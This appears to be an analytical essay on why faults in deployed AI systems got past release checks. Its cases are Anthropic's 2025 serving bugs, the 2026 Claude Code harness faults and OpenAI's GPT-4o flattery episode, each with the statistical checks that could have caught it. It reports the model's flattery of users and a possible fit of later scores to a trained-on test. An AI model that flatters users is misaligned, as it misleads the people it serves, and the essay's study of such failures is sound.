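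An average over all traffic is a poor way to find a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose misrouting lowered the success rate of the affected requests from 80% to 70%. The overall rate would fall by 0.08 points, and a canary would need about 3.9 million requests per group to detect the drop. If engineers compared the two types of server directly, they would need about 290 requests from each. Code that checked whether each request had reached the right type of server would find the fault at the first misrouted request.

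Code can also search for stray characters, and Anthropic has added tests that do so.

The compiler bug was harder to find. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to pick the most likely tokens, and under certain settings that method returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Running the approximate and exact methods on the same inputs, across the settings used in live service, could have exposed the difference without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method.

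### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next spring, faults in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to weeks of complaints. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and the settings it sent to the model.

| Change | In use | What the checks had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
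| Old reasoning cleared from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | No problem |
| Limits on message length | 16 to 20 April | No loss in weeks of testing |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests correctly found that medium effort slightly reduced quality, and Anthropic judged that users would accept this in return for speed. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium.

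Counting how many people switched back to high would therefore have made users look satisfied, even though many who stayed at medium had probably never thought about the setting. An A/B test of the two defaults could have measured how much work users had to redo or, as Cursor does, how much of the agent's code they kept. If 80% of sessions needed no rework at high effort and 78% at medium, about 6,500 sessions per group would be enough to detect the difference.

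**Memory.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. The new version was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, a bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every turn. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of the reasons for its actions, becoming forgetful and repetitive.

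The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests of its parts and of the whole system, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

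One scripted run could have caught it. The script would start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send several more messages and check that the reasoning produced since the break was still there. The hard part is thinking of that case and testing it on the build that customers use.

A canary could also have found the bug if engineers had measured resumed sessions separately. Suppose 5% of sessions are resumed after an hour, and the bug cuts their success rate from 80% to 60%. The success rate across all sessions then falls by one point, which takes about 25,600 sessions per group to detect. Looking only at resumed sessions, engineers would need 80 per group, and about 1,600 total sessions per group would include that many. The cost of resumed sessions might have revealed the bug even sooner, because the bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored work. Anthropic believes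 this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

During the investigation, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms.

The 25-word limit on text between tool calls passed because the first set of evaluations was too narrow. A broader set later showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give a margin of error, but chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears in both models. Given the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, about four runs of a 500-task suite per version would usually reveal a 3-point loss. But if brevity does no harm on the tasks in the suite, more runs won't reveal any harm it does on other tasks.

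Anthropic released the instruction together with Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed poorer work could not tell whether the model or the prompt had caused it. Releasing them a week apart, or testing all four combinations of old and new model and prompt, would have separated their effects.

Since each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like random variation. But one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing straight away, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the method is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The refund shop could track how often its agent reads the policy before paying, and investigate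 if that share suddenly falls.

### Sorting the faults by cause

| Fault | Why it got through | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Missing test, wrong metric and overruled warning | Offline test or replay with a flattery grader |
| Misrouted requests | Weak measurement | Canary results split by server type |
| Corrupted output | Missing test | Automatic search of live replies |
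| Compiler bug | Missing test and weak measurement | Comparison of exact and approximate methods |
| Lower default effort | Wrong metric | A/B test that measures rework |
| Lost reasoning | Missing test | Scripted test of a resumed session |
| Limits on length | Missing test | Broader offline suite |

Some of these labels are debatable. The lower effort setting could count as an overruled warning, because the tests had detected the loss and Anthropic accepted it.

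Collecting more of the same data would have solved few of these problems. In most cases, the team needed to ask a new question or look separately at a small group of sessions. Red-teaming would probably have helped little, since no attacker was involved. Having many checks did little to catch the lost reasoning because the reviews and tests all had the same gap, which is the risk described in the Swiss cheese argument.

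### Did the companies' changes help?

OpenAI added flattery tests to its release process and said problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a launch even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for users.

OpenAI's next major model flattered people less. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.052 on an offline flattery test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests with live users, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had used a flattery score as a reward in training, so the offline result may partly reflect training to the test. The A/B results are stronger evidence, though they also depend on OpenAI's own definition of flattery.

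OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about distress by 65–80%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

These results show that the models improved, but not whether OpenAI would now listen to uneasy testers when users' ratings are good. The commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, according to the same report, ChatGPT's head told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

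Anthropic responded to the 2025 faults by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on its live systems. When complaints resumed in 2026, the company could immediately rule out the layer that had failed before. This may mean the new checks worked, but the new faults arose in the harness, where checks on the model's servers would not find them.

After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic said that more staff would use the same build as customers, and that it would release changes gradually if they might reduce Claude's intelligence. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) describes the team's progress as of July. A designated owner has to approve every change to the prompt, and different models have different prompts. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests for its automated reviewer. The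 team also writes tests for behavior that annoys users, such as Claude stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Cat Wu of Anthropic said the team does not have complete confidence that a prompt change is an improvement.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) has the best figures. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reversed 20% more changes in total, so users may not have encountered fewer faults. The period also starts after the April fixes, so the figures can't show what those fixes achieved. They also leave out faulty changes that the team hasn't yet reversed, and the change to the effort setting took over a month to reverse.

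Complaints have continued. Users were criticising Claude Opus 5 within a week of its July release (Maier, 2026, *Both Columns, One Vendor*), but complaints follow most releases and don't establish that anything got worse.

Independent measurement is difficult. For *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, a developer writing as NinjaHawk (2026) put the same 78 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day from 24 September. The questions came from a pool of 2,336. In screening, the model had always got about 97% of the pool either right or wrong, so those questions were of little use for detecting small changes. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last, with a standard error of 1.8 points on each change from the first period. The test found no significant decline, but at the usual 5% level it would detect a true 3-point drop only about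 40% of the time. It also used a fixed version of Claude Code, so it could not have caught a new fault in the harness like those of the spring.

### The failures that companies publish

All of these cases became public because users noticed something wrong. They complain about flattery and forgetfulness but would not complain about the refund agent's overpayments, and a company that never discovered the overpayments would have nothing to publish. Companies also rarely announce that a check stopped a bad version before release. Airbnb's report of a version it held back is an exception, and so is NinjaHawk's finding of no decline.

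Published failures can't show how often checks fail. Suppose one company builds 100 faulty versions in a year and stops 97 of them, while another builds six and stops three. If each publishes accounts of only the three it missed, a reader can't tell which company has the better checks.

The companies also write these accounts themselves. In OpenAI's account, the warning was vaguer than its employees remember. Anthropic says it cleared old reasoning to reduce delays and users' costs when they resumed a session, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected it was cutting its own costs. Outsiders can't settle either point from the published evidence.

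The missing tests look more obvious in hindsight than they were. OpenAI could have foreseen the flattery, because a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and the company's rules covered it. Few people would have predicted a bug that appeared only after an hour's break and was hidden by two unrelated experiments. Teams can't write a test for every such combination, so they also need gradual releases and a quick way to reverse them.

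The refund shop can reduce this bias in its own records by logging every faulty version, including those that never reached customers, and noting which check or complaint exposed the fault. Suppose that after a year the log lists 20 faulty versions, 16 of which the release gates stopped. The gates then caught at most 80% of the faulty versions, because some versions that passed may have faults nobody has found yet.
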